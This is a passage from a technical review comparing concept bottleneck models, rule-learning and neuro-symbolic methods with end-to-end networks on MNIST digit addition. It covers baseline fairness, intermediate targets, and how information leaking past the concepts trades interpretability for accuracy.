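Here $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing rule $s$. The factor $t_{s,i}$ is 1 if concept $i$ is irrelevant to that rule, the concept's probability if its role is positive, and one minus that probability if its role is negative. When every concept probability is 0 or 1, the product is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.

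The rules for 17 are

- first is 9, second is 8, and no other digit in either image;
- first is 8, second is 9, and no other digit in either image.

For the images 9 and 8, suppose the selector gives the first of these rules a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. Only the first rule holds, so the result is 0.95 and the model answers "yes". For two 9s, neither rule holds, so the model answers "no" whatever probabilities the selector gives them.

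A selector could leave the rules less informative than they should be. If it uses a rule only when it has already detected a 9 and an 8, the rule would give right answers even if both digits were marked irrelevant. Debot and colleagues added a term to the training objective to discourage this. For each example with the answer "yes", the term multiplies together a factor for every concept in the chosen rule. The factor is 1 if the role agrees with the concept's true value, one half if the role is irrelevant, and 0 if the role contradicts it. The product is 1 for the complete 9 + 8 rule and one quarter for a rule that ignores both digits. They also reset the selector every 40 passes through the training data so that it wouldn't get stuck with a poor early choice of rules.

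In every run, CMR found the correct rule for each of the 100 digit pairs. The selector received concept predictions here, rather than the image features it received in the test without concepts for 0 and 1, so CMR had to work from the digit concepts as an ordinary bottleneck does. Its accuracy of 97.25% was statistically indistinguishable from the 97.41% of the neural network, an opaque task predictor, so using readable rules did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

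The rulebook is finite, so people can check it before using the model. Debot and colleagues verified that no rule requires an image to show two digits at once. Deep Concept Reasoner can't be checked this way because there is no list of all the rules it might generate.

### What happens when the rulebook is too small

Debot and colleagues also trained CMR with room for only nine rules per sum. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so at least one of them can't have its own rule. The model learned rules that cover more than one pair, both for 9 and for other sums. One such rule, for the sum 3, treats 1 and 3 as irrelevant in the first image and 0 and 2 as irrelevant in the second, and excludes every other digit. The selector can use it for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0.

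That rule also matches 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, which don't add up to 3. The model can still answer correctly if the selector avoids the rule for those pairs, but then the selector does part of the addition. Nobody can read the selector, so a user can't predict the model's answers from the rulebook alone.

The researchers then added all but one of the missing rules by hand and trained the model for another 100 passes. When they supplied 1 + 2, for example, the merged rule for 3 became the correct rule for 3 + 0. In every run, the final learned rules matched the true ones. An expert who knows part of the rule can therefore add it to CMR and let the model learn the rest, which puts CMR between a bottleneck that learns everything and a neuro-symbolic model that learns only the digits.

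*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends CMR to also learn rules between concepts. On addition, the model learned that an image shows a 0 if it shows no other digit, and that 5 and 2 make 7. It predicted concepts about as accurately as an ordinary neural network.

### A learned circuit against a supplied one

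The most direct comparison between learning the rule and receiving it comes from Chen and colleagues. Their model has a network that gives ten probabilities for each digit, followed by a probabilistic circuit. This is a network of additions and multiplications that represents how often each combination of digits and sum occurs. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two digits, the model computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} p(y \mid a_1, a_2)\; p(a_1 \mid x)\; p(a_2 \mid x)$$

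This is DeepProbLog's formula with one change. In DeepProbLog, the program sets $p(y \mid a_1, a_2)$ to 1 if the digits add up to $y$ and to 0 otherwise. The circuit instead stores the probability of the full combination of digits and sum, and divides it by the probability of those digits with any sum. For 9, 8 and 17, both probabilities are about 0.01, so the result is 1.

Chen and colleagues built the circuit in two ways. In one version, an algorithm learned the circuit's structure from the labelled examples. It repeatedly searched for variables that were independent of each other, which it could multiply, and for clusters of similar examples, which it could add. In the other version, they wrote the circuit themselves, with one product for each of the 100 digit pairs. They trained all models on 28,000 pairs with the same ResNet-34 image network, and ran each five times.

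| Model | Sums right |
|---|---|
| Circuit written from rules | 99.19 ± 0.08 |
| Circuit learned from data | 99.17 ± 0.11 |
| End-to-end network | 99.06 ± 0.08 |
| Concept embedding model | 98.74 ± 0.10 |
| Bottleneck, linear predictor | 98.61 ± 0.03 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 94.60 ± 2.05 |

Learning the circuit instead of writing it lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, much less than the spread between runs. But the two versions differ less than their names suggest, because the researchers derived the "human" rules by listing the combinations in the training data and weighted each rule by how often its combination occurred. Both circuits in effect summarize the same labelled examples, and both summaries are correct because the examples cover all 100 pairs.

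The learned circuit is also harder to read than CMR's rulebook. Chen and colleagues warn that the learning algorithm may produce far more nodes and connections than necessary. Instead of reading the circuit, users can check which pair of digits contributed most to an answer. For correct answers on this task, it was nearly always the true pair.

### A table of sums is not yet addition

CMR, Deep Concept Reasoner, the decision trees and the circuits all learn which sum belongs to each combination of digits. They don't have to learn that changing a digit from 3 to 4 always raises the sum by one. A rule for 3 + 5 doesn't help with 4 + 5, so a model of this kind needs examples of every combination. It will have no rule for any combination missing from a small training set, whereas a program for addition covers them all.

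The difference grows quickly with longer numbers. With two-digit numbers, the sum 99 has a hundred combinations, five times as many as CMR's rulebook could hold in this experiment. To avoid listing every combination, a rule learner would have to learn the columns and the carry separately. That requires concepts such as "the first column carries a 1", which the labels in these studies don't include. The evidence that a learned rule matches a supplied one therefore applies to small tables with many examples of every entry.

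### How much to blame on the linear predictor

In the CMR study, the linear and neural-network bottlenecks had almost the same concept accuracy, 99.76% and 99.75%, and both passed on hard values. The whole gap in their task accuracy, 0% against 97.41%, must therefore come from the task predictor and the way it coded the answer. The neural network's remaining 2.59% of errors come from misread digits, since it got everything right when it received the true ones. That leaves no loss of accuracy to attribute to the bottleneck itself. Debot and Marra call the dependence on the chosen concepts a key weakness of bottleneck models, but the ten digits contain everything this task needs.

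Even the linear predictor loses almost no accuracy when the model picks the class with the highest score. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the linear bottleneck was 0.45 points behind the end-to-end network and 0.57 behind the learned circuit. Part of this gap also comes from errors in recognizing digits. When Chen and colleagues kept the linear layer but replaced twenty separate yes-or-no concepts with one ten-way choice per image, concept accuracy rose from 98.64% to 98.99%. The ten-way choice builds in the fact that each image shows exactly one digit, which a model with separate concepts has to learn from the data.

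## Were the end-to-end networks given a fair comparison?

Several of the best-known comparisons used weaker end-to-end networks than they could have. When trained on tens of thousands of pairs of images, stronger end-to-end networks come within about a percentage point of concept-based models' accuracy at adding two digits. With only a few hundred pairs, or with more images to add, they are still much less accurate, even when both kinds of model use similar image networks.

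Published scores for end-to-end networks on the two-image task range from 83% to 99%. Two of the higher scores come from studies of newer systems. Pryor, Dickens and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPSL*, tested a system that combines neural networks with weighted logical rules. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested programs written in Scallop, a logic language that can pass training signals back to a neural network. The table shows the percentage of correct sums with each study's largest training set.

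| Study | Extra help for the concept-based model | End-to-end | Best concept-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debot and colleagues | digit labels | 83.3 | 97.4 |
| Manhaeve and colleagues | rule | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| Pryor and colleagues | rule | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* | rule | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Richards and colleagues | rule | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | digit labels | 99.1 | 99.2 |

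The concept-based scores vary by only two points across the six studies, while the end-to-end scores vary by sixteen, so the size of the gap between them depends mostly on the end-to-end network. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences, since the network that scored 96.3% was trained on 25,000 pairs and the one that scored 93.5% was trained on 30,000.

Debot and colleagues' scoring requires all nineteen outputs to be right, which may explain part of the lowest score. A single bad run could also be responsible for most of the shortfall. There were only three runs, and two at 92% and one at 66% would produce almost exactly the published average and standard error.

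The image network matters too. The two highest scores come from residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. This design makes deep networks easier to train.

Another choice is whether the end-to-end network reads both images with the same weights. Sharing weights lets it learn what digits look like from both images in every pair, instead of learning the ten digits separately for each position. Rule-based models for this task normally share weights, so a baseline that doesn't is at a disadvantage unrelated to readable concepts or addition.

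### A baseline of the same size

Pryor and colleagues describe both models layer by layer. The end-to-end network applies two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units to each image. It then joins the two lists of 100 numbers and passes them through a layer of 84 units to nineteen outputs, one for each sum. If it uses the same weights for both images, this network has 46,771 adjustable parameters. The digit classifier inside NeuPSL has 44,426, so neither model has a meaningful advantage in size.

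The baseline also got at least as much tuning. The researchers tried twelve combinations of learning rate and batch size for it at each of three training-set sizes. For NeuPSL they tried twelve combinations of settings once, on 300 pairs, and used the best one throughout. The results are averages over ten training sets:

| Training pairs | End-to-end | NeuPSL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
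| 25,000 | 96.30 ± 0.30 | 97.34 ± 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 78.99 ± 1.14 | 93.66 ± 0.32 | 14.7 |
| 300 | 17.16 ± 0.62 | 82.58 ± 2.56 | 65.4 |

With plentiful data, this tuned baseline is nearly three points better than Manhaeve and colleagues' network. The two are about equal with 3,000 pairs, and the tuned baseline is worse with 300. A carelessly chosen baseline therefore doesn't explain the advantage of rule-based models on small training sets. If anything, that advantage is larger than it appeared in the older experiment. In Pryor and colleagues' tests, DeepProbLog scored 85.6% with 300 pairs, and its spread fell to 1.3 points from the 25 that had made its earlier average so unreliable.

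The choice of baseline matters more for adding two-digit numbers. With 12,500 examples, the tuned network got only 23.9% of these sums right, compared with 93.9% for NeuPSL. Other end-to-end networks have scored 61%, 79% and 84% on the same kind of task. So a single low score on two-digit addition is weak evidence of what end-to-end training can achieve.

Pryor and colleagues also tried giving a network perfect concepts without the rules. The task was to judge whether a 4×4 Sudoku grid made of digit images is valid, meaning that no digit repeats in any row, column or square. Half the grids were valid. One network received the pixels and another received the sixteen correct digits. Neither generalised, even with 64 training puzzles. NeuPSL, which had the rules, reached 70% with about 16 puzzles. Reading the digits was therefore not the only obstacle. However, the second network was at a slight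 disadvantage because it received each digit as a single number. That coding places 3 closer to 4 than to 1, which is irrelevant in Sudoku.

### The same image network on both sides

Richards and colleagues come closest to changing only the combining step. Both models use the same small residual network to process each image. The end-to-end model turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers and passes these lists to a two-layer neural network that predicts the sum. The Scallop model replaces the two-layer network with a program for addition. To save time, it uses only the $k$ most probable digit combinations for each answer, and the scores below are for $k = 5$.

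The researchers also tested the models on images damaged by fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and rotation. They report what share of its accuracy each model lost, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Images to add | End-to-end | Scallop | End-to-end, damaged images | Scallop, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 50 | 63 |
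| 5 | 28.3 | 96.8 | 12 | 51 |

With two clean images, the network is 0.2 points behind. The gap in Manhaeve and colleagues' experiment was 3.7 points, so using a good image network with a small neural network on top removes about 95% of it. The remaining gap may be noise. MNIST's 10,000 test images make 5,000 pairs if each image appears once, and at this level of accuracy the choice of test pairs alone typically shifts a score by about 0.2 points.

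The models differ on damaged images in a way that doesn't show on clean ones. If misread digits were the only source of error, Scallop's scores would mean it reads 85% to 87% of the damaged digits correctly, whether it adds two, three or five. On the same assumption, the end-to-end model's scores for two and three digits would mean it reads only 78% to 80% correctly. Either its image network learned less robust features, or the network on top handles unfamiliar inputs badly. So two models can be equally accurate on clean test images without having learned equally good solutions.

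With five images, the end-to-end network's accuracy collapses. Richards and colleagues attribute this partly to class imbalance, since very small and very large sums are rare. But class imbalance can't be the direct cause of most errors. If all digits are equally common, sums of at most 9 or at least 36 make up only 4% of examples, so a network that got all of them wrong could still score 96%.

The experiments with less data suggest that the end-to-end network may instead have had too little training data to learn the five-image task. On three images, it scored 17.8% with 5% of the training data, 27.9% with 10% and 93.1% with 25%. Scallop scored 91.7%, 94.5% and 96.4% with the same amounts. The network seems to need a certain amount of data before it learns the rule, and then its accuracy rises abruptly. Its 28.3% on five images is close to the 27.9% it scored on three images just before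 that jump, so more data might well have produced the same jump on five.

The difficulty also depends on the rule. When the task was to count how many of five images showed a 3 or a 4, the same end-to-end design scored 97.5% and Scallop scored 98.5%. The count has six possible answers and depends only on whether each image shows one of those digits, so there are 32 combinations to learn from. The sum of five digits has 46 possible answers and 100,000 combinations.

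*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) matched the image network on a task with eight images. Each image showed a 1 or a 2, standing for "true" or "false", and a hidden list of logical rules with exceptions determined a yes-or-no answer. Neither model received the rules or any digit labels. The concept-based system started with an empty rule list and random network weights. In each generation it produced many variants with different rules, trained their networks, and selected one based on how well they did on validation data.

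The concept-based model's median accuracy was close to 99% and the end-to-end network's was above 98%, so there was almost no gap. But eight true-or-false values have only 256 combinations, and there were 20,000 training examples, or roughly 80 per combination. As in single-digit addition with 30,000 pairs, a network can train on every case many times.

Thoma and colleagues conclude that the drawback of readable rules in their experiment is computing time, which seems right. But each end-to-end network had only one attempt at training, and some failed to converge, which made results vary widely between runs. The rule-learning system also got stuck at times, for example when its network classified every image as the same digit, but it could try again in later generations. Restarting the end-to-end network several times and keeping the run with the best validation score would have made the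 comparison fairer.

### Four learned layers above one digit network

Takemura and Inoue kept their digit network, which ends in ten units, and replaced the addition rule above it with four kinds of trainable layer:

- a single linear layer;
- a multilayer network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units;
- a self-attention layer, which learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others;
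- an outer-product layer, which multiplies every value for one image by every value for the other and feeds the products to a linear layer.

The outer-product version is the most interesting because it is a bilinear layer, which can reproduce DeepProbLog's formula exactly with the right weights. The only difference is that those weights are not given in advance.

The published scores cover only digits, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap in sums any of these layers closes. The test would be informative if it also reported scores for sums and matched units to digits in whatever order fits best before scoring them, because training on sums alone doesn't determine which unit stands for which digit.

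The same paper also shows how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the comparison. Takemura and Inoue's matrix-based method classifies 88.5% of digits correctly in one MNIST-Addition experiment and 95.4% in another.

The conditions in these four studies were as follows. "Network" means the end-to-end model and "rival" the concept-based one.

| | Pryor and colleagues | Richards and colleagues | Thoma and colleagues | Takemura and Inoue |
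|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit labels | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Rule | rival only | rival only | neither | rival only |
| Image network | similar | same | same | same |
| Parameters | 46,771 for the network, 44,426 for the rival | network has two extra layers | network has two extra layers | network has extra layers |
| Training examples | 300 to 25,000 | 5% to 100% of the data | 20,000 | 10,000 |
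| Tuning | 12 settings per data size for the network, 12 once for the rival | – | fixed settings | fixed settings |

### Why intermediate targets can help a network that is large enough

Intermediate targets, such as digit labels, can help training find a solution even if they add nothing to what the network can represent.

Part of the reason is that an answer contains less information than the concepts behind it. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the outcome of a fair coin toss. Labels for two random digits carry $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Their sum carries

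$$-\sum_{s=0}^{18} p(s)\log_2 p(s) \approx 4.03$$

bits, and the fact that the sum is odd or even carries one.

The timing of the feedback also matters. If a network learns to read one image perfectly but still ignores the other, its predictions of the digit labels improve immediately. If the only label is whether the sum is odd, its predictions don't improve until training has made progress on both images. Ordinary sums lie in between. Knowing one of two digits reduces the uncertainty about the sum from 4.03 bits to 3.32. Knowing one of five reduces it only from about 4.73 bits to 4.57, so learning to read the first image improves the predictions only slightly.

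But weak early feedback can't be the whole explanation. When the task is to count the 3s and 4s among five images, recognising one image reduces uncertainty about the count by a similar amount, from 1.79 bits to 1.62, and the end-to-end network learned that task well. The number of combinations the network must learn probably matters at least as much.

In the classic experiment on this question, Gulcehre and Bengio trained networks to detect whether all the pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) in an image were of the same type. According to *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018), their generic fully connected networks reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their alternative had an intermediate layer of eleven units that built the structure of the task into the network. When such a layer is trained with labels for the type of shape in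 each part of the image, it is in effect a concept bottleneck.

*A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* later solved the original task completely without intermediate targets, although the earlier failure had looked like strong evidence that some tasks need them. Its networks used four newer techniques: batch normalization (which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale), a smoother activation function, the Adam optimiser and better starting weights. The earlier networks had failed because of how they were trained. An end-to-end network that fails at addition may likewise fail more because of its training method than because it lacks concepts.

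Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, found both a surprising success and a clear failure of end-to-end training. Their network received pictures of two numbers, each with up to seven digits, and had to draw a picture of the result. It had three hidden layers of 256 units each and learned from 150,000 examples without digit labels. They repeated the experiment with symbols instead of pictures, coding each digit as a list of zeros with a single 1. The table shows the percentage of wrong digits in the results.

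| Task | From pictures | From symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Subtraction | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Multiplication | 71.5 | 37.6 |
| Addition with Roman numerals | 74.3 | 0.7 |

An error rate of 1.9% per digit would leave about 87% of seven-digit sums entirely correct if errors were independent. That is far better than the end-to-end networks that got no four-digit sums right on MNIST. The task was easier, though, because the digits were printed in one font at fixed positions and there were many more examples. The network also drew each digit of the result separately, so it didn't need an output for every possible sum. Still, the result shows that an end-to-end network can learn to add long numbers. Hoshen and Peleg also found first-layer units that each responded to a particular digit in a particular position, so the network had developed something close to digit concepts by itself.

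The network learned to add Roman numerals almost perfectly from symbols but failed from pictures. Hoshen and Peleg attribute this to the difficulty of learning to read and add at the same time, made worse by numbers up to 35 numerals long. The network failed at multiplication from both symbols and pictures, which suggests that the combining step was the problem there. Digit labels would probably have helped with Roman numerals much more than with multiplication.

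Supplying symbols removes the reading problem instead of helping the network solve it, so this experiment doesn't directly test intermediate targets. The network was also fully connected and trained with plain gradient descent with momentum. Given the pentomino reversal, the Roman-numeral failure may not occur with modern training.

### What a matched comparison would look like

The obvious missing model is an end-to-end network with digit labels as an auxiliary target. It would have one output for the sum and another for the digits, both fed by the same image network. The sum would not have to pass through the digit output, but the image network would learn from the same labels as a concept bottleneck model. None of the four studies with closely matched image networks included such a model. The most similar one, the DeepLog model that used the rule only during training, did not use digit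 labels.

A full comparison would cross the type of help with the presence of a bottleneck:

| Help in training | Without a bottleneck | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | end-to-end network with shared image weights | the same network with ten units per image in the middle |
| Sums and digit labels | the same network with an extra digit output | concept bottleneck model |
| Sums, digit labels and the rule | the same network, trained on extra pairs made with the rule | digit classifier followed by an addition program |

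Most published comparisons are between an end-to-end network trained only on sums and a concept-based model that is also given concept labels or the rule for combining concepts, so they mix the effect of the bottleneck with the effect of the extra help. Comparing the two kinds of model with the same help would measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, and comparing one kind of model with and without the help would measure how much the help adds.

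The last row shows that a network without an addition program can also benefit from the rule. Given 600 labelled digit images, a researcher can pair any two and calculate the correct sum, which turns 300 training pairs into 360,000. The pairs would contain no new handwriting, but they would cover every combination of the available digits. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute their baseline's poor results on small training sets to a shortage of combinations.

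In a fair comparison, all six models would have the same image network, training images, scoring rule and tuning budget. Each would be run enough times to tell a real difference of a few tenths of a point from chance, and would also be tested with 300 pairs and with longer numbers, where the current gaps are largest.

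## Does information that bypasses the concepts buy accuracy at the price of interpretability?

Information that bypasses the concepts raises accuracy when the concepts leave something out or when the task predictor is too simple to combine them, but the concepts then no longer account for the whole answer. The bypass is unnecessary for single-digit addition with all ten digits as concepts, because a bottleneck with a flexible task predictor loses accuracy only where it misclassifies digits.

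Designers can build such a bypass on purpose. A model with a side channel computes

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x), h(x))$$

where $g(x)$ contains the predicted concepts and $h(x)$ is anything else that a network extracts from the input. Nobody labels $h(x)$, so training can fill it with whatever helps to predict the answer. The simplest design, the hybrid bottleneck, adds a group of unlabelled units next to the concept units.

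### Two vectors for every concept

A concept embedding model attaches its side channel to the concepts themselves. For each concept, a network computes two vectors (lists of numbers) from the image. One, $v^+$, is for when the concept is true, and the other, $v^-$, is for when it is false. From these vectors the model also computes the probability $p$ that the concept is true, and it then mixes them:

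$$v = p\,v^+ + (1 - p)\,v^-$$

Suppose the two vectors for "the first image shows a 3" are (2, 1) and (−1, 4), and $p$ is 0.7. The mixture is 0.7 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 4) = (1.1, 1.9). The model joins the mixtures for all concepts into one list and passes it to the task predictor. The original paper, *Concept Embedding Models*, used a linear layer for this step, while the later addition experiments used a neural network. If a user confirms that the image shows a 3, the model sets $p$ to 1 and passes on (2, 1) instead. Training randomly replaces some probabilities with the true values to make the task predictor respond to such corrections.

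Extra information enters through the vectors. The concept labels record only whether each concept is true, so they constrain $p$ but put little constraint on the vectors. Another image of a 3 might produce (2, −5) instead of (2, 1), and the task predictor can use the difference. In Debot and Marra's version for digits, the network computes every vector from both images together, so the vector for "the first image shows a 3" could even contain the sum. Rounding $p$ to 0 or 1 doesn't prevent this, because the model then uses one of the two vectors, and the numbers in that vector still depend on the image.

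The extra room can improve accuracy substantially. On a synthetic task whose concepts don't determine the answer, *Concept Embedding Models* reports accuracy up to 45 points higher than that of ordinary bottlenecks. On a face-recognition task with only six concepts and 256 classes, its model was 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

Another result in the same paper is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then used a linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The predictions were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid bottleneck. They count this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but it also means that vectors named after 28 attributes carry usable information about 84 others. Correlations between attributes explain some of that, but the vectors for "has white wings" also group birds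 by species, so they encode more than the named attribute.

### Leakage as an undesigned side channel

An ordinary bottleneck with soft values can pass on extra information without any added units. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage: a concept's value may reveal more than its true label would about another concept, or about the answer. In both cases a person reads a probability of 0.02 as "no", while the task predictor may treat 0.02 differently from 0.01.

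A clothing dataset shows how large the effect can be. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used images of ten types of clothing and accessories with eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags uniquely. But T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are all shoes. The best strategy that uses only the true concepts gets four types always right and the other six right a third of the time:

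$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{3} = 0.6$$

A soft bottleneck scored 91.1% on this task, close to the 92.7% of a network without concepts. Two models that used hard concept values scored 53.8% and 58.2%. When the researchers replaced the soft bottleneck's predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell to about the 60% ceiling, because the replacement erased the information the model had been using to tell a shirt from a pullover.

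*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* makes the same point with pictures of objects on a robot arm. The models had to name an object's shape from concepts that covered other properties. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but the ordinary soft bottleneck named 99.9% of the shapes correctly, while two models restricted to hard values named only 24.2%. So nearly all of the soft bottleneck's success came from information that its concepts are not supposed to contain.

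The researchers also measured leakage, here meaning how much the models' internal values revealed about a property that had no concept of its own. These values removed 43% of the uncertainty about the property in a concept embedding model, which represents concepts as vectors, compared with 35% in a network without concepts and 28% in an ordinary bottleneck.

Their remedy is a penalty that pulls each concept unit towards a fixed value, such as 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. A unit that always has one of two values can't carry any other information. The penalty lowers accuracy more when the concepts leave out more of the information needed for the answer. As they increased the penalty, accuracy on the shapes fell from 92.7% to 46.0% and then to 24.9%, almost the same as with hard values. On birds, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

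Hard values limit leakage, because $k$ yes-or-no values can distinguish at most $2^k$ cases, but they don't rule it out. Without the concepts for 0 and 1, two images have sixteen concepts between them. These allow 65,536 patterns, but only 81 correspond to possible readings of the digits. If the error in the sum could change the concept predictor, the predictor might learn to use an impossible pattern, such as "2 and 7 at once", as a code for a 1. Debot and Marra prevent this by using hard values and blocking the task error from changing the concept predictor.

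### Deleting the concepts for 0 and 1

Debot and colleagues' test with missing digits compares pure bottlenecks with models that have a side channel. With hard concept values, a pure bottleneck can reach at most 82% accuracy, because it has to guess whenever an image shows a 0 or a 1. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got right.

| Model | All digit concepts | Without 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
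| Bottleneck, neural network | 97.41 | 72.51 ± 2.42 |
| Bottleneck, boosted trees | 96.73 | 76.54 ± 0.54 |
| Bottleneck, decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 ± 0.44 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 92.24 ± 1.37 |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44 | 92.94 ± 1.15 |
| CMR | 97.25 | 94.65 ± 1.99 |

The three models at the bottom are 10 to 13 points above the ceiling, so they must have used information that the concepts don't contain. 36% of pairs include a 0 or a 1, and a model using the concepts alone can get at most half of these pairs right. To reach its score, CMR must have got at least 85% of them right, even if it got every other pair right. The same calculation gives 80% for the concept embedding model and 78% for Deep Concept Reasoner.

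Those two models did no worse without the concepts than with them, so they could evidently recognize a 0 or a 1 directly from the images. With the full set of concepts, they were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the bottleneck with a neural network, so a side channel doesn't always improve accuracy.

CMR's rules can explain a correct answer in a way that would also justify a wrong one. For the sum 4, the model learned a correct rule for 2 + 2 and another that requires a 3 and no other known digit. The second rule is for 1 + 3 but fits 0 + 3 equally well, so the neural selector has to tell the 0 from the 1 and use the rule only for 1 + 3. A user reads "the sum is 4 because there is a 3", but that explanation would equally support answering 4 for 0 + 3. For sums from 11 to 18, which never involve a 0 or a 1, CMR learned the correct rules.

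In principle, the selector could determine every prediction by itself. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can represent any yes-or-no classifier with just three rules: one that always holds, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. The selector picks the first rule to predict "yes" and whichever of the others fails to predict "no". CMR can therefore match a black box whatever concepts it uses, but as Debot and colleagues acknowledge, its readable rules don't necessarily explain anything.

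### Interpretable inputs and interpretable functions

Debot and Marra distinguish interpretable representations from interpretable functions. A model has interpretable representations if its answers depend only on quantities that people can understand, which here are the concepts. It has an interpretable function if a person can follow how it calculates the answer, as with a linear layer or a short list of rules.

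A model can have a calculation that is easy to follow without relying on the concepts, or rely on the concepts without being easy to follow. For example, a linear layer could give every concept a weight of zero and use one side-channel unit that already contains the answer. The calculation would be easy to follow, but it wouldn't explain how the model reached that answer. A large neural network could instead ignore its side channel and base its answers only on the concepts, but nobody could see how it combined them.

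To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra cut it. They replace $h(x)$ with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data or a learned constant. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_{\text{full}}(x) = \hat{y}_{\text{cut}}(x))\big]$$

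If 600 of 1,000 test answers stay the same, the estimated score is 60%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true score within about 4.3 points of 60% with 95% confidence.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is accurate, since wrong answers can also stay the same. But accuracy and independence constrain each other. Cutting the side channel can lower accuracy only by changing answers, so

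$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{cut}} \le 1 - \text{SIS}$$

In the experiment without 0 and 1, CMR was 94.65% accurate, but it could not have exceeded about 82% without its side channel, so its score was at most about 87%. No training method could make a model with those concepts both that accurate and fully independent of its side channel.

The score can also be turned into a training objective. Debot and Marra add a penalty for the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities:

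$$\log p_{\text{full}}(y) + \alpha \log p(c) - \beta\, D(p_{\text{full}}, p_{\text{cut}})$$

Training maximises this quantity. The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the model to rely less on its side channel.

### Accurate or independent on MNIST-Addition

The ten digits determine the sum, so a side channel can't add any relevant information to the concepts. It can still help a simple task predictor by combining the concepts for it. In Debot and Marra's XOR example, the side channel can supply "the first concept is true and the second is false" and "the first is false and the second is true", so the linear layer only has to check whether either holds. For addition, the side channel could supply the combination "3 and 5", or the sum itself.

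Models with a simple task predictor, such as Deep Concept Reasoner and a model with a linear layer, were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. Without it, Deep Concept Reasoner has to use one fixed rule for each sum, but nine digit pairs add up to 8, and a single rule can describe only one of them exactly. These models have interpretable functions, but on this task they stay accurate only by giving up interpretable representations.

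Models with a neural task predictor, including the concept embedding model, could be accurate without relying on the side channel, but they relied on it unless the penalty discouraged it. Ordinary training does not favour the digits over an equally useful but uninterpretable vector. With the penalty, these models became ordinary bottlenecks in practice, with the same accuracy and the same opaque step for combining concepts.

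The comparison is slightly uneven because Debot and Marra replaced the side channel with a learned constant in penalised models and with its training average in the rest. That average may be unlike any vector the task predictor was trained on, which alone could change some answers. But a model that didn't use its side channel would give the same answers with any vector, so the low scores show that the models depend on it.

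Like the simpler models, CMR was accurate only when its selector was active, although it should have been able to add without it. Debot and Marra treat CMR's choice of rule as a side channel because the selector, a neural network, uses the images to make it. With the side channel cut, CMR applies all its rules and answers "yes" to a sum if any of them holds, so a complete table of digit pairs would add perfectly.

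The problem was the rules the model learned. A merged rule, such as the one for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, gives wrong answers for other pairs unless the selector avoids it, and cutting the side channel removes the selector. An earlier study by Debot and colleagues found correct rules for all 100 pairs, but it used a training term that rewards complete rules. Debot and Marra switched that term off, which probably explains much of the difference.

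They then trained decision trees on the true digits and sums, added the trees' rules to CMR's rulebook, and let the model learn three more. This version was nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence. A rulebook is therefore expressive enough for addition, and the obstacle was learning rules that work without a selector. This is the study's best evidence that a model can combine accuracy, readable inputs and a readable function on MNIST-Addition, although the task is small enough for a tree to list every case.

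### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary for a useful model, because complete concept sets are rare outside such benchmarks. A doctor may reasonably prefer a model that detects a disease from features nobody has named to one that misses it because those features aren't in its concept set.

A declared side channel may also be better than a hidden one, because it gives the model another place to put extra information and so reduces the pressure to distort its concept values. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch off their side channel during training, so the model has to learn to answer from the concepts as well. A user can also switch it off to get an answer based only on the concepts. On the clothing task, this model scored 92.4% with the side channel, while a version trained without one scored about 57%.

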